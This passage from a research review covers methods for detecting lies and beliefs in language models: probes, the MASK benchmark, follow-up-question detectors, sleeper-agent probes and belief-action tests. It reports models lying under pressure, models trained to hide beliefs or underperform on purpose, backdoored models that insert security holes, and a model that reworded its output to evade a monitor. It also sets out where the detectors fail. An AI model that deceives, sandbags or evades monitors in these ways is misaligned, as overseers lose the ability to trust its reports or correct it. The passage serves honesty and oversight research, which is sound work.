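To show convincingly that a probe detects a model's beliefs, researchers would need to show that it meets all four standards under harder conditions than most tests impose. The probe should be accurate even where truth differs from the properties that usually accompany it, including on popular misconceptions that the model itself rejects. Its output should stay the same when irrelevant remarks are added, and it should work on new prompts without refitting. Changing the activations along the probe's direction should alter the model's choices as well as its words, and should do so more than a random change of the same size. None of the probes in these studies has passed all of these tests.

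For some purposes, it would be enough for a probe to detect what is commonly accepted instead of what the model believes. If a model gives a dangerous dose for a common medicine, a probe that detects "accepted by doctors" would catch the error as well as one that detects belief. The difference matters when an agent reports on its own work, for example by saying that it ran the tests or didn't delete a file. Such claims have no common opinion for a probe to detect, and a probe trained on facts about cities may have learned nothing that applies to them.

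## Whether contradictions reveal lying

Many of the contradictions described so far could be honest mistakes or faults in the measurement. To find those that involve lying, researchers give a model a reason to say something false and compare its answer with what it says when it has no such reason. The refund test and MASK, the honesty benchmark by Ren and colleagues, both work this way.

### How MASK separates lies from confusion

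Most of MASK's 1,500 examples concern a fact that the model may already know, such as whether the San Diego Zoo has living woolly mammoths. A human-written pressure prompt gives the model a reason to say something false. The model may have to speak for a company, continue a misleading draft, stand by a falsehood it has already told, or write disinformation on request.

The researchers give the model the pressure prompt once. Separately, they ask a neutral question about the fact three times. If it is a yes-or-no matter, they add two indirect questions whose answers should agree with the first. Another language model reads each reply and records which claim it makes, if any. A phrase like "some people say" doesn't count as a claim. A program then compares the results:

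| Neutral answers | Answer under pressure | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| All say there are no mammoths | There are no mammoths | Honest |
| All say there are no mammoths | There are mammoths | Lie |
| All say there are no mammoths | Avoids the question | Evasive |
| Contradict one another | Anything | No belief |

When Ren and colleagues labelled 150 examples by hand, their verdicts matched the automatic ones 86.4% of the time.

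A contradiction counts as a lie only when the model answers consistently under neutral questioning but contradicts that answer under pressure. A monitor that combined all contradictions into a single score would lose this distinction and might rate a confused model as more worrying than a dishonest one.

MASK's headline score has the opposite bias. It is 1 minus the share of examples in which the model lies, so evasions and missing beliefs count towards it just as honest answers do. These make up about 25% to 35% of responses on Scale Labs' *MASK* leaderboard, depending on the model. If a model lies in 30 examples out of 100, is honest in 40, evades in 20 and has no belief in 10, its score is 70%. Ren and colleagues also calculate a version that excludes the no-belief cases, which here gives 60 out of 90, or 67%. Excluding the evasions too would give 40 out of 70, or 57%.

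About a quarter of the examples have no neutral question. In these, the prompt states the truth, as in the scene with the secret service agent, and MASK assumes that the model believes it.

### What MASK has found

In the first results, from 2025, no model was explicitly honest in more than 46% of examples. Of the ten models in the main table, Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied least, in 26.6% of examples, and Grok 2 lied most, in 63.0%. Models trained with more computing power knew more of the answers (a rank correlation of 0.87) but tended to be less honest about them.

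Honesty varies much more among newer models, with scores on the Scale Labs leaderboard ranging from about 42% to 96% in October 2026. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 95% when it could reason before answering, compared with 82% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning and 72% without. *Replicating the MASK benchmark on the latest frontier models* describes tests of seven newer models. Most still followed the old trend or did worse, but two were much more honest than their training compute would predict, and were also among the most accurate. More capable models therefore don't have to lie more, and the difference probably comes from how developers train them.

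xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) supports this. The company uses MASK as its measure of deception and found that training the model to be honest reduced its rate of lying. However, a developer who trains a model to do well on a measure may improve the score more than the behaviour. Later cards for SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* and SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* list a test named MASK-Rectified, whose scores may not be comparable with the original ones.

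A MASK score can also serve as a warning before a model is released. According to *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, xAI's framework set a limit of 50% dishonesty on the benchmark. A week after publishing it, the company announced Grok Code Fast 1, which had already scored 71.9%. xAI released the model anyway, arguing that the result was not a serious concern because it didn't expect people to use a coding model widely as a general assistant.

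It is also unclear what the pressure prompts measure. Ren and colleagues avoided obviously fictional scenes and placeholder names such as "John Doe", and left out prompts that might give a model new evidence. But when Smith and colleagues asked four Google models whether they would expect to see such prompts in real use, all except Gemma found most of the MASK sets much less plausible than prompts from real users. When asked who had probably written them, Gemini 2.5 Pro often guessed an AI safety researcher. The question itself may have made the models suspicious. Still, if a model recognises the scene as a test, its answer may be weak evidence of what it would do elsewhere.

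### Easy and hard versions of the same question

MASK's prompts give the model a motive to lie, but Wu, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies*, looked for deception without such a motive in the prompt. They started from a finding in psychology that people are more likely to reveal what they believe when a question is simple, because answering takes less mental effort.

A model receives a list of invented people, facts about who can contact whom, and rules, such as that if Ann can contact Bo and Bo can contact Cy, then Ann can contact Cy. A hard question asks about a long chain of people, and an easy one asks about a smaller part of the same problem. The deceptive behaviour score is based on how often the model gets the hard question wrong and the easy one right in the same conversation. Wu and colleagues treat the answer to the easy question as the model's belief and the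 answer to the hard one as what it chooses to express.

They ask everything again with the wording reversed, in case a model prefers the word "yes" or "no". The score is the square root of the product of the two rates. If the mismatch occurs 30% of the time with the original wording and 20% with the reversed wording, the score is √(0.3 × 0.2), or about 0.24.

A second score, for deceptive intention, measures whether the errors lean in one direction. For questions of equal difficulty, let R be the model's accuracy where contact is possible divided by its accuracy where it isn't, and let R′ be the same ratio with the wording reversed. Then

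intention score = ½ log(R × R′).

Suppose a model that tends to answer "yes" is right 90% of the time when contact is possible and 45% when it isn't, so R is 2. Reversing the question, as in "Is Ann unable to contact Cy?", swaps the correct answers, so R′ is 0.5. The product of R and R′ is then 1, and the score is 0. But if the model tends to answer that contact is possible however the question is worded, R and R′ are both 2, and the score is log 2, or about 0.69.

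Across 16 models, the two scores generally rose together as the questions became harder, and larger models didn't always score lower. Wu and colleagues interpret high scores on both as strong evidence of deception the model starts on its own.

They concede that the behaviour score can't distinguish deliberate deception from guessing when the hard question is too difficult. The intention score should help if the guesses are random, but errors on difficult problems often favour one answer. A model that loses track of a long list might usually assume the chain is complete, and it would then score high on both measures without intending to deceive. The rise with difficulty also fits this explanation, and the model has nothing obvious to gain from a false answer about invented people. The test probably finds systematic mistakes more often than lies.

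### Unrelated follow-up questions

Pacchiardi and colleagues (2023) tried to detect lies by following a suspicious answer with 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions. For each question, they recorded how much more probable the model found "yes" than "no", and they trained a classifier on these 50 numbers. The method relies on lying having some side effect on the model's other answers. It doesn't look for contradictions, because there is no particular way a liar should answer an unrelated question. The classifier had an AUROC of 0.76 on lies that served a goal.

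Cooney and two colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute tested the method on newer models. When a prompt told a model to lie or gave it a reason to, the method did well, with a median AUROC of 0.93. They then tested it on models trained to lie without any such prompt. One was trained to believe that its user was a woman. It used the feminine forms "allée" and "contente" when asked for a French translation of a sentence about going to the bakery, but when asked directly, it denied having any information about the user's gender.

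The translation shows the model's revealed belief, which contradicts what it says. The researchers kept only training examples in which the model's written reasoning contained the hidden belief, then checked whether that belief affected new tasks. The models based on Qwen 3.6 27B used the trained gender in 78% of the new cases. Those trained to do badly at mathematics in English reasoned about doing so on 94% of new problems.

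On the trained liars, the unrelated-question method had an AUROC of only 0.62. Its balanced accuracy, which averages the share of lies caught and the share of honest replies cleared, was 0.50, no better than guessing. Part of the failure comes from the subject of the lies, because the method also did badly on models that were prompted, rather than trained, to keep the user's gender secret. In July 2026, 19 teams entered a contest to build the best lie detector. According to EleutherAI, a research group that took part, the organisers' version of the method averaged 0.567 across three families of models and two datasets.

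### Asking whether an answer is true

Another approach is to ask the model to rate its own answer. Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2026), in *Confidently Deceptive*, asked for two ratings with each response. Belief is how likely the answer is to be correct, and commitment is how firmly the model could defend it if challenged. An honest speaker would usually give similar ratings for both, but a liar may be ready to defend a claim they believe is false.

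The experiments tested Qwen3-32B, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4.7-Flash on ethical dilemmas, scenes with conflicting incentives, and parts of MASK. A separate model read each answer and the reasoning before it, then decided whether the answer was deceptive. When prompts asked for a false answer, average belief in the deceptive answers was at most 0.12, while commitment was between 0.21 and 0.52. Telling Qwen to be as certain as possible raised its commitment on the ethical dilemmas from 0.44 to 0.85, but its belief stayed below 0.08.

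Results from prompts that didn't ask for anything false are more relevant to monitoring. For Qwen and GLM, belief was 0.22 to 0.49 lower in deceptive answers than in other answers, while commitment was only 0.02 to 0.18 lower. Low belief detected Qwen's deceptive answers with AUROCs of 0.88 and 0.86 on the two sets of questions, and GLM's with 0.72 and 0.83. Asad and colleagues also report AUROCs up to 0.99, but these pool prompts that ask for falsehoods with prompts that don't, so part of the score may come from distinguishing the two kinds of prompt.

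The role the model was playing doesn't fully explain the low ratings. In a fresh conversation that showed only the question and the answer, Qwen and GLM rated their belief in their unprompted deceptive answers at 0.16 to 0.56 on average, compared with 0.77 to 0.81 for their other answers.

In 78% of comparisons between two deceptive answers to the same prompt, people said they would be more likely to follow the one with higher commitment. Training Qwen on nearly 22,000 examples of unethical choices raised its commitment to deceptive answers by about 0.10 on the other two sets of questions, but hardly changed its belief. A belief question could therefore still catch such a model lying, even though its lies had probably become more convincing.

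However, the belief rating comes with the deceptive answer, so it can't warn of the deception in advance. The rating may also detect wrong answers in general, not just deceptive ones, since a model can honestly doubt a mistaken answer. Getting an earlier signal from the model's activations may be difficult too. Asad and colleagues' probes could recover the model's recognition that an answer was deceptive, with AUROCs of 0.92 to 0.96, but there was no evidence that this recognition was active while the model was writing the answer.

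The method also depends on the model's report. Asad and colleagues tested models that other researchers had trained to answer questions falsely whenever the user's message contained an irrelevant trigger, such as a female name. Two of these models gave their false answers average belief scores of 0.84 and 0.87. In one of them, none of the confidence ratings distinguished false answers from correct ones. We can't tell from the ratings whether the training changed what the models believed when the trigger appeared or changed only their answers and ratings.

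### Deception probes

A deception probe, unlike a truth probe, is meant to detect whether the model is deceiving someone. In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained one on facts preceded by instructions to be honest or deceptive. On test sets that included role-play, simulated insider trading and deliberate underperformance, its AUROC was between 0.96 and 0.999.

They also reported that the probe caught at least 96% of deceptive replies with a false-alarm rate of 1%. Cooney and colleagues found an error in the code that set the threshold, and correcting it lowered the share caught to 73.2%. The error didn't affect the AUROC, but it matters for using the probe as an alarm, which requires a threshold.

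The high scores haven't carried over reliably to other kinds of lies. In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) tested probes on Mistral Small 3.1, a 24-billion-parameter model. The table compares a standard probe with one trained on half of the same test set, using activations recorded after a follow-up question about deception.

| What the model lies about | Standard probe (AUROC) | Probe trained on that kind of lie (AUROC) |
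|---|---|---|
| What it is, on instruction | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Knowing the user's gender | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| The answer to a dangerous question | 0.31 | 0.82 |
| Knowing how to do something dangerous | 0.13 | 0.95 |

In the last row, the probe usually ranked false denials as more honest than truthful answers. All six standard probes the researchers tried at this depth had the same problem, with scores from 0.12 to 0.19, possibly because "I don't know how to do that" resembles the polite refusals models give in ordinary conversation. Reversing the probe's output would fix the result in this row but ruin the one in the first, so a developer would need to know in advance which kind of lie to expect.

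In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) studied why probes fail to transfer. They trained a probe on role-play scenes with Llama-3.1-8B. It scored 0.874 and 0.706 on two versions of the insider-trading test and 0.606 on deliberate underperformance. Probes trained directly on these sets scored between 0.87 and 0.95, so the activations contained the necessary information.

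The researchers broke the role-play activations into the 100 directions along which they varied most, then searched for a few that also worked on the new lies. A probe using only 8 to 15 of them did nearly as well as one trained on the new lies. The probe still learned from role-play how to weight the directions, but choosing them required labelled examples of the new lies. When a language model instead chose them from descriptions of what each seemed to represent, the score rose from 0.706 to 0.881 on one insider-trading test, but only from 0.606 to 0.662 on deliberate underperformance.

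A developer could instead train many probes, each for a different kind of deception. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) tests this with 16 types. The probe built for a given type beat a general probe in 12 cases, and some scores were nearly perfect, such as 0.999 for evasion. But in half the cases, at least three probes built for other types did better than the matching one. People's labels for kinds of deception evidently don't correspond closely to what the probes detect.

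A detector with an AUROC around 0.7 can still miss most deception when false alarms must be rare. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) reports five probes with AUROCs between 0.57 and 0.72 on unfamiliar kinds of deception. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, they caught only about 2% to 8% of the deceptive cases.

Probes were also worse at detecting the trained liars. Cooney and colleagues found that the median balanced accuracy of a probe like Goldowsky-Dill's fell from 0.85 on prompted lies to 0.52 on trained ones. They then built a probe that reads the model's activations as it answers "Did you lie?", and its accuracy fell less, from 0.81 to 0.65. Across 31 models with 2 billion to a trillion parameters, more capable models were generally easier to catch when a prompt made them lie, but there is no comparable evidence for trained lies.

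### Detectors that read the conversation

Simple methods that read the text often detect lying as well as probes do, or better. The best detector for Cooney and colleagues' models trained to lie was another language model, which read their replies and reasoning and reached a balanced accuracy of 0.82. This comparison favours the language model detector, because the researchers had selected the lying models for reasoning that showed their hidden beliefs.

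In the July contest, EleutherAI's main detector didn't use the suspect model's activations either. It had a small trusted model answer the user's question, list the factual claims in the suspect's reply, and judge whether any were false or misleading. The detector scored 0.926 on average. Adding the suspect model's own assessment of its reply, and sometimes a probe, raised the score to 0.945. All five linear probes that EleutherAI tested ranked at least one unfamiliar dataset backwards.

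EleutherAI questions how far this counts as lie detection, since the trusted model mostly checks facts. The model can't check a claim if it lacks the relevant information, and it may miss an agent that misleads its user by leaving things out of a report.

Training a language model to detect some types of lies doesn't ensure that it can detect others. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) collected about 200,000 examples from eight families of models and fine-tuned Gemma 3 models to say whether an answer was a lie. The AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 for types of lies in the training data, but was only 0.70 to 0.75 for other types, hardly better than without fine-tuning. The largest Qwen3 model they tested reached 0.98 to 0.99 without fine-tuning. Models generally did better when asked whether "the AI in this conversation" had lied than when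 asked whether they themselves had, perhaps because the first question doesn't require a model to step out of a role.

### Warnings before the first word

The lie detectors described so far generally work on answers that the model has already given. A different experiment showed that a probe can sometimes give a warning before harmful behaviour starts. Hubinger and colleagues (2024) had trained models to behave normally until a trigger appeared. One model, for example, wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted security holes when the year was 2024.

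In *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents*, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) built a probe for models with planted harmful behaviour, without using examples of that behaviour. They compared a model's activations with "yes" and with "no" as the answer to a question such as "Are you doing something dangerous?" They then used the difference as a direction along which to measure the model's activations just before each reply began. This measurement separated prompts that would trigger the planted behaviour from those that wouldn't, with an AUROC above 0.99.

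The probe gives its warning less than one reply ahead. Software could block the answer in that time, but a person couldn't investigate it. The trigger was already in the prompt, so the probe may have detected that the trigger had worked rather than any plan to cause harm. Smith and colleagues suggest that such a model may be carrying out a conditioned reflex, and that methods that detect it may not detect a model that develops a harmful aim without anyone planting one. Like the detector that Li and colleagues trained on an agent's earlier steps, the probe doesn't compare two beliefs.

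### Deciding which answers are lies

Testing a lie detector requires answers already labelled as lies, and Smith and colleagues argue that nobody yet has the right examples. They worry most about strategic deception, in which a system tries to give someone a false belief to achieve something. To label a case as strategic, a researcher has to know what the model believes and wants, which is what the detector is supposed to help find out.

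They compare models with animals. A dog may whine at the door when it only wants to play in the garden. Its owner forms a false belief, but the dog may simply have learned that whining opens the door. By contrast, a poker player who bluffs is thinking about what the opponent will believe. Changing the circumstances can help tell these cases apart. If the owner becomes sceptical and the dog keeps whining in the same way, the whining is probably a learned habit.

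The same test is harder to apply to a model. Smith and colleagues describe one that summarised loan applications and received rewards for favouring certain nationalities. A monitor penalised it for mentioning nationality, so it learned to describe the disfavoured applicants in more critical language. This might have been a plan to deceive the monitor, or a habit that training had rewarded.

They also examined an earlier version of the dangerous-question test on which Moustafa and colleagues' probes scored badly. In it, a user asks a multiple-choice question about viruses, says that the correct answer will help build a biological weapon, and demands a single letter. Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter, which the test would label as a lie. But it then told the user that its response was an attempt to disrupt the plan. A model trying to deceive the user would probably not explain this to them.

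A detector could have an easier target, which is any statement that the model believes to be false, whatever its reason for making it. Cooney and colleagues define lying this way, which removes the need to prove intent. Researchers still have to establish what the model believes, however, and a prompt can change that, as in Smith and colleagues' example of Gemini accepting that it was Qwen.

Researchers can also take labels from a model's written reasoning, which sometimes contains an explicit plan to deceive. Smith and colleagues accept this method for current models but see two problems. It labels any lie that the model doesn't write about as honest, and a detector could score well just by recognising words about deception. Cooney and colleagues acknowledge a similar circularity in their own work. Proving that a model secretly believes something is already a form of lie detection, so researchers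 can only build test cases from lies they can already detect in some way.

Hopkins and colleagues' work shows how much the labels can matter. They began with answers that changed under pressure, then had GPT-5 review each case with full information about how they had produced it. About 25% of the labels changed, including 46% in the group of examples that tested whether a model judges a message differently when it seems to come from itself. In another group, the prompt taught the model that a star marked the right answer. The model then chose a starred wrong answer and gave a plausible explanation that didn't mention the star. The researchers had counted this as a lie, but the model may have had no access to the cause of its choice.

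Cooney and colleagues respond to the dispute by distinguishing two uses of a detector. Claiming with high confidence that a model has no hidden goal requires knowing what the model believes, and they conclude that current detectors are far from supporting such a claim. But a developer who only wants to know which conversations to investigate can use a detector that responds to something correlated with lying. For that purpose, labels can be based on what an agent did, such as deleting a file it had been told to keep, without settling what it believed.

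## Whether beliefs predict actions

The methods described so far compare a model's answers with one another or with its activations, but an agent does most of its harm through actions, such as deleting a file or approving a payment. Beliefs help predict actions only if the two are related. If what an agent says about a file's importance is unrelated to whether it deletes the file, then knowing whether the statement is true, sincere or consistent with its other answers won't help predict the deletion. A conflict between belief and action wouldn't be a useful warning either, because it would occur as often in harmless work as in harmful work.

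### Betting against a stated probability

Pal and colleagues, who also tested whether models follow Bayes' rule, looked for this connection in the bets models make. They took 366 questions from Metaculus that opened after the training data of their seven models ended. One was whether OpenAI, DeepMind or Anthropic would have revenue of at least $100 billion in 2027. They asked each model to write down a probability, and also obtained one from the answers T and F, as in their diabetes test. They then told the model the market's probability, gave it an imaginary $100 and asked it to bet.

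Suppose the market puts the revenue question at 45.4% and the model puts it at 55.4%. A ticket that pays $1 if the answer is yes costs $0.454 but is worth $0.554 to the model, so by its own estimate each dollar spent on Yes earns 22 cents on average. Each dollar spent on No loses 18 cents. The model should therefore bet on Yes, and how much depends on its goal. If it wants the most money on average, it should stake the whole $100. If it wants to maximise the average logarithm of its money, which makes large losses count for more, it should follow the Kelly criterion:

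share of capital to bet = (belief − price) / (1 − price) = 0.100 / 0.546 ≈ 0.183, or $18.30.

A model might get the amount wrong because it is bad at arithmetic, so the side it chooses is the better test. Models bet on the side favoured by their own probabilities at most 79% of the time, under either goal and with either way of obtaining the probability. Choosing at random would give 50%, and the two GPT-4o models bet against their own probabilities more than half the time. With the logarithmic goal, most models' bets were further from the right amount than a bet of zero would have been.

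The stronger models were clearly able to bet correctly. When Pal and colleagues offered bets on a fair coin at a price of 25% or 75%, GPT-4o and both Gemini 2.5 models staked exactly the right amount on the right side every time. The models were also fairly consistent in the main experiment, where the sides they chose under the two goals correlated at 85% to 90%. Their bets therefore followed some pattern, but the researchers could not have inferred it from the probabilities.

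Ordinary measures of quality were poor predictors of which models would bet in line with their beliefs. The table shows rank correlations across the seven models. A positive number means that models with better forecasts or better calibration (probabilities closer to how often things happen) also placed bets closer to the right amount.

| How they obtained the belief | Goal | Correlation with calibration | Correlation with accuracy |
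|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of T or F | Average money | −0.46 | 0.54 |
| Probability of T or F | Average logarithm | −0.25 | 0.64 |
| Written probability | Average money | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| Written probability | Average logarithm | 0.11 | 0.64 |

With only seven models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.79 to be unlikely to arise by chance, and none of the correlations in the table does. The negative correlations for calibration are therefore weak evidence that well-calibrated models bet worse, and the table doesn't justify skipping the betting test.

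Some of the mismatch may come from the experiment's design. The models saw the market's price only when they placed the bet, and a sensible forecaster would treat that price as evidence. Adjusting for it could explain bets of the wrong size but not bets on the wrong side, because a belief that moves part of the way towards the price stays on the same side of it. The betting prompt also told the model to form its own estimate first, so the bet might follow a second estimate that differed from the recorded one. Pal and colleagues print a sample prompt that works through a bet on Yes but none on No, which may have tilted the models towards Yes. They accept that some of the inconsistency could come from poor methods for extracting a model's confidence.

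### Testing a reported belief without knowing the goal

Bets are convenient because the prompt states the agent's goal. In other settings, an observer usually doesn't know the goal. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, found that a reported belief still has testable consequences in such cases. They assume only that the agent chooses roughly sensibly, with some randomness, and that its goals concern the outcome and its own action.

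If a reported belief contains all the model's information about an outcome, the model's action should reveal nothing more about that outcome. This condition is called sufficiency. Suppose a model reports a 30% chance of heart disease for each of 100 patients, 30 of whom have it, and diagnoses the disease in 40 of the 100. Sufficiency would require about 30% of both the diagnosed and undiagnosed patients to have the disease. If 20 of the 40 diagnosed patients have it, but only 10 of the other 60 do, the model used information in its diagnoses that it left out of its reported probabilities.

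Their other condition is that as the reported risk rises, the model should shift towards actions that make more sense when the patient is ill. Neither condition is enough alone. For example, an agent that reports random probabilities and acts at random passes the sufficiency test, because its actions are unrelated to the patient's health. Yamin and colleagues proved that when both conditions hold, an observer who sees only reports, actions and outcomes cannot distinguish the model from a roughly rational agent that holds the reported beliefs.

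The tests covered GPT-5 with high and with minimal reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout. Each model judged patients in four medical tasks and could diagnose the condition, rule it out or decline to decide. All 16 combinations of model and task failed the sufficiency test, though for most models the failure was small. Adding the model's action to its reported probability reduced the error in predicting the diagnosis by about 5% to 6% on average for GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1, and by 15% for Llama. Choices clearly changed with beliefs in the expected direction in nine combinations, and in the opposite direction in only one, Llama's judgements about feverish children.

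The same experiment also tested whether the models' probabilities were consistent with one another. If 30% of patients smoke, and a model gives smokers a 20% risk and non-smokers 10%, its overall risk estimate should be 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 13%. The models often broke this rule, and those that did well on the tests comparing beliefs with actions did not necessarily do well on this one. A monitor built on consistency checks could therefore flag a model that acts on its stated probabilities and miss one that doesn't.

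### One belief behind sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder assumed that each of a model's answers is a noisy sign of a hidden number between 0 and 1, rather than the belief itself. They then tested whether that number could predict the model's other answers.

The researchers used 500 cases from each of three areas: patients who might have chronic kidney disease, games of Werewolf (in which players try to identify a hidden enemy), and social science experiments whose results the model had to forecast. They gave the model 16 separate prompts for each case. In three of them, the model had to say how likely something was, as a number, a range or a rating from "very unlikely" to "very likely". In the other 13, it had to make decisions, such as whether to screen the patient.

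Twelve of the decisions came in four matched sets of three. In one set, the first prompt was an instruction to screen a patient if the chance of disease was at least 33.3%. The second offered a bet that won two points if the patient had the disease and lost one point otherwise. In the third, missing a sick patient was twice as bad as screening a healthy one. An agent that wants the best average result should treat these as the same decision and switch from no to yes at a probability of one third in all three. The other sets had switching points of 20%, 10% and 5%.

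For decisions, the statistical model is

log odds of saying yes = b × (log odds of z − log odds of t),

where z is the hidden belief, t is the threshold at which the model says yes half the time, and b is how sharply it switches. If t is 0.4 and b is 4, the model says yes 2% of the time when its belief is 0.2 and 96% of the time when its belief is 0.6. Smolin and Wilder estimated t and b for each prompt from some of the cases. In new cases, they inferred z from the three probability answers and predicted the 13 decisions, then did the reverse.

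The measure of accuracy was concordance, the share of pairs of cases that the predictions put in the right order. It extends the AUROC to answers with more than two values. The nine models ranged from Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra. Concordance was between about 0.80 and 0.95 for the most capable models and much lower for weak ones. Allowing two hidden numbers instead of one hardly improved the predictions. For the best models, the formula also worked on a subject area and a way of wording decisions that it had not been fitted to, but its predictions for weaker models became considerably less accurate there.

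A developer wouldn't usually need 16 prompts. In the best models, the single written probability had over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers combined. In weak models, it summarised the model's belief less well, and the belief itself was a weaker predictor of the model's actions.

It matters which conversation the probability comes from. Smolin and Wilder had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason about a case five separate times, then asked for a probability five times after each piece of reasoning. Differences between the pieces of reasoning accounted for about half of the variation in the answers on a given case. The probabilities also predicted decisions better when both followed the same reasoning. A monitor that questions a fresh copy of an agent may therefore detect what the model tends to believe but miss what that particular agent has just concluded.

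### Matching numbers and predictable choices

Pal and colleagues found models betting against their beliefs, while Smolin and Wilder found that a single belief explained nearly everything a model did. The strength of the models accounts for part of the difference. Pal and colleagues tested models from 2024 and 2025, three of them small, and one of their two methods for eliciting a belief gave the model no chance to reason. The strongest model in Smolin and Wilder's study was much newer, and all their prompts told the model to reason first. Smolin and Wilder's weaker models behaved more like those in the betting experiment, and often said yes only at a higher probability when the decision was worded as a bet.

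The two groups also meant different things by "consistent". Pal and colleagues required bets to match beliefs, so a model whose belief is above the price should bet on Yes. Smolin and Wilder required only that an observer who has learned a model's habits can predict its choices. For example, a model should accept a bet that wins two points or loses one at any probability above one third. If its actual threshold is 0.7 and b is 4, it accepts only about 15% of the time when it puts the chance at 60%. Pal and colleagues would count most of those cases as contradictions, though the model may just be cautious about bets. Smolin and Wilder would call it coherent, because it nearly always accepts at 90% and hardly ever at 30%, so anyone who knows its threshold can predict what it will do.

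The betting experiment was also the harder of the two, because when a model's belief is close to the market price, a small change in the belief can move it to the other side of the price and reverse the correct bet. The same change would hardly affect a ranking of patients whose risks range from 5% to 60%.

For an early warning, predictability is a more useful standard than exact numerical agreement between a model's beliefs and its choices. A monitor that flagged every numerical mismatch would mostly catch cautious or clumsy models. A monitor could instead learn how a model usually turns beliefs into choices and look for departures from that pattern. It would first need many examples of the model's ordinary decisions, but Smolin and Wilder tested only isolated choices, where the model's actions did not affect the next question.

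### The belief-action gap in a grid

Agents make decisions in sequence, and each action changes the situation. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, studied such decisions in a simple nine-by-nine maze. The agent, built on OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, has to collect a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. At every step it receives the whole maze as text, reasons, and moves one cell. The experiment covered 200 runs and 3,194 decisions.

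The researchers trained probes to read the agent's position, whether it had the key and whether the door was open, and combined the results into a probability for every possible situation. To estimate what the agent wanted, they used inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for the values that would best explain an agent's choices. The belief-action gap is the value lost by choosing the actual move instead of the best single move given the probed belief:

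gap = (highest expected value of any move) − (expected value of the chosen move).

Suppose the probes assign a 70% probability to the agent being in one cell and 30% to another. Moving right is worth 5 from the first cell and 1 from the second, while moving up is worth 2 and 4. Moving right has an expected value of 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 1 = 3.8, and moving up has 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 4 = 2.6. If the agent moves up, the gap is the difference, 1.2. An agent that knew its location could always pick the better move and expect 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 4 = 4.7, which is 0.9 more than moving right. The gap excludes this 0.9 because acting under uncertainty is not a failure to act on one's beliefs.

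Okcu and colleagues compared the move the agent made after reasoning with the move it made when forced to answer immediately.

| Average over all decisions | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Belief-action gap | 0.467 | 0.268 |
| Value of knowing the exact situation | 0.214 | 0.314 |
| Uncertainty of the probed belief (entropy) | 1.494 | 2.085 |

Reasoning brought the agent's actions closer to its beliefs, even though the probed beliefs became less precise. In situations the probes had not trained on, they located the agent to within one cell 95.5% of the time before reasoning and 60.8% afterwards. The agent's better choices evidently didn't come from a more precise representation of its location, at least in the activations the probes read.

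The size of the gap is less certain than its direction, because an agent will seem to act against its beliefs if the researchers have estimated its values badly. The estimated values predicted only 29% of new moves before reasoning and 45% afterwards, compared with 25% for guessing among four moves. The researchers also estimated values separately for the two conditions, so the gap may have shrunk after reasoning partly because the estimates fit better.

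Three decisions that the researchers examined closely don't depend on these estimates. In each, the agent walked into a wall, although the model correctly answered that the way was blocked when they asked about the same maze separately. In the reasoning they analysed, the agent's preferred move changed 682 times, but any of six reports about the surroundings became right or wrong in only 14 of those changes. When the preferred move went from good to bad, all six reports often stayed correct.

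### Changing the text and changing the activations

To find out what controls the agent's choice of move, Okcu and colleagues altered its reasoning partway through. When they gave the agent one maze position with reasoning from another, it mostly followed the substituted reasoning, assigning an average probability of about 60% to 67% to the move that matched that reasoning and 13% to 17% to its original move. Inserting a single sentence claiming that the second-ranked move was correct changed the choice in every case where the agent had been less than 70% committed to its eventual move, and in 62.5% of cases where it had been at least 95% committed. Inserting a neutral sentence changed the choice 9.6% of the time.

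Editing the activations had much less effect. Adding a direction associated with a particular move produced that move in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as adding a random direction of equal size. Replacing all the activations for the last 12 words or word pieces of reasoning with those from another decision produced that decision's move in 20.8% of cases. Yet a classifier could predict from these activations how firmly the agent had committed to a decision.

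These interventions show that written reasoning strongly influences what the agent does, but they don't test whether beliefs do. The inserted sentence named a move, not a fact about the maze, and the edited direction also stood for a move. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* comes closer, with experiments that push a model's activations towards a different belief about its opponent. In simple two-option games, this moved play towards what the new belief called for in about 70% of trials, where chance is 50%. In a poker game, the rate for gpt-oss-20b was at chance. The models also left a lot of their information unused. In about 95% of the two-option games, a program choosing the best reply to the belief that probes read from the model's activations would have earned more than the model did. However, the probes were trained on the right answers about each opponent, so they may have picked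 out the most accurate information in the activations rather than the information the model was acting on.

In the maze experiment, the agent's preferred move typically settled halfway through its reasoning. When the text announced the decision, the preference had nearly always settled earlier, by a median of 523 tokens. Belief reports also helped a little in forecasting mistakes. Okcu and colleagues took 5,283 points where the agent preferred a good move and tried to predict whether it would switch to a worse one within three sentences, which it did 347 times. They scored the forecasts by average precision, which is roughly the share of alarms that are correct, averaged over stricter and looser alarm thresholds. Random alarms would score 0.066. A forecast based on the agent's confidence, its progress and its latest change of preference scored 0.273, and adding the belief reports raised this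 to 0.334.

The reports came before the mistake and added information that behaviour alone did not reveal, so this is the kind of predictive evidence an early warning needs. However, the improvement was modest, the reports came only three sentences earlier, and the mistake was a wrong turn in a maze.

### Correct diagnoses and bad decisions

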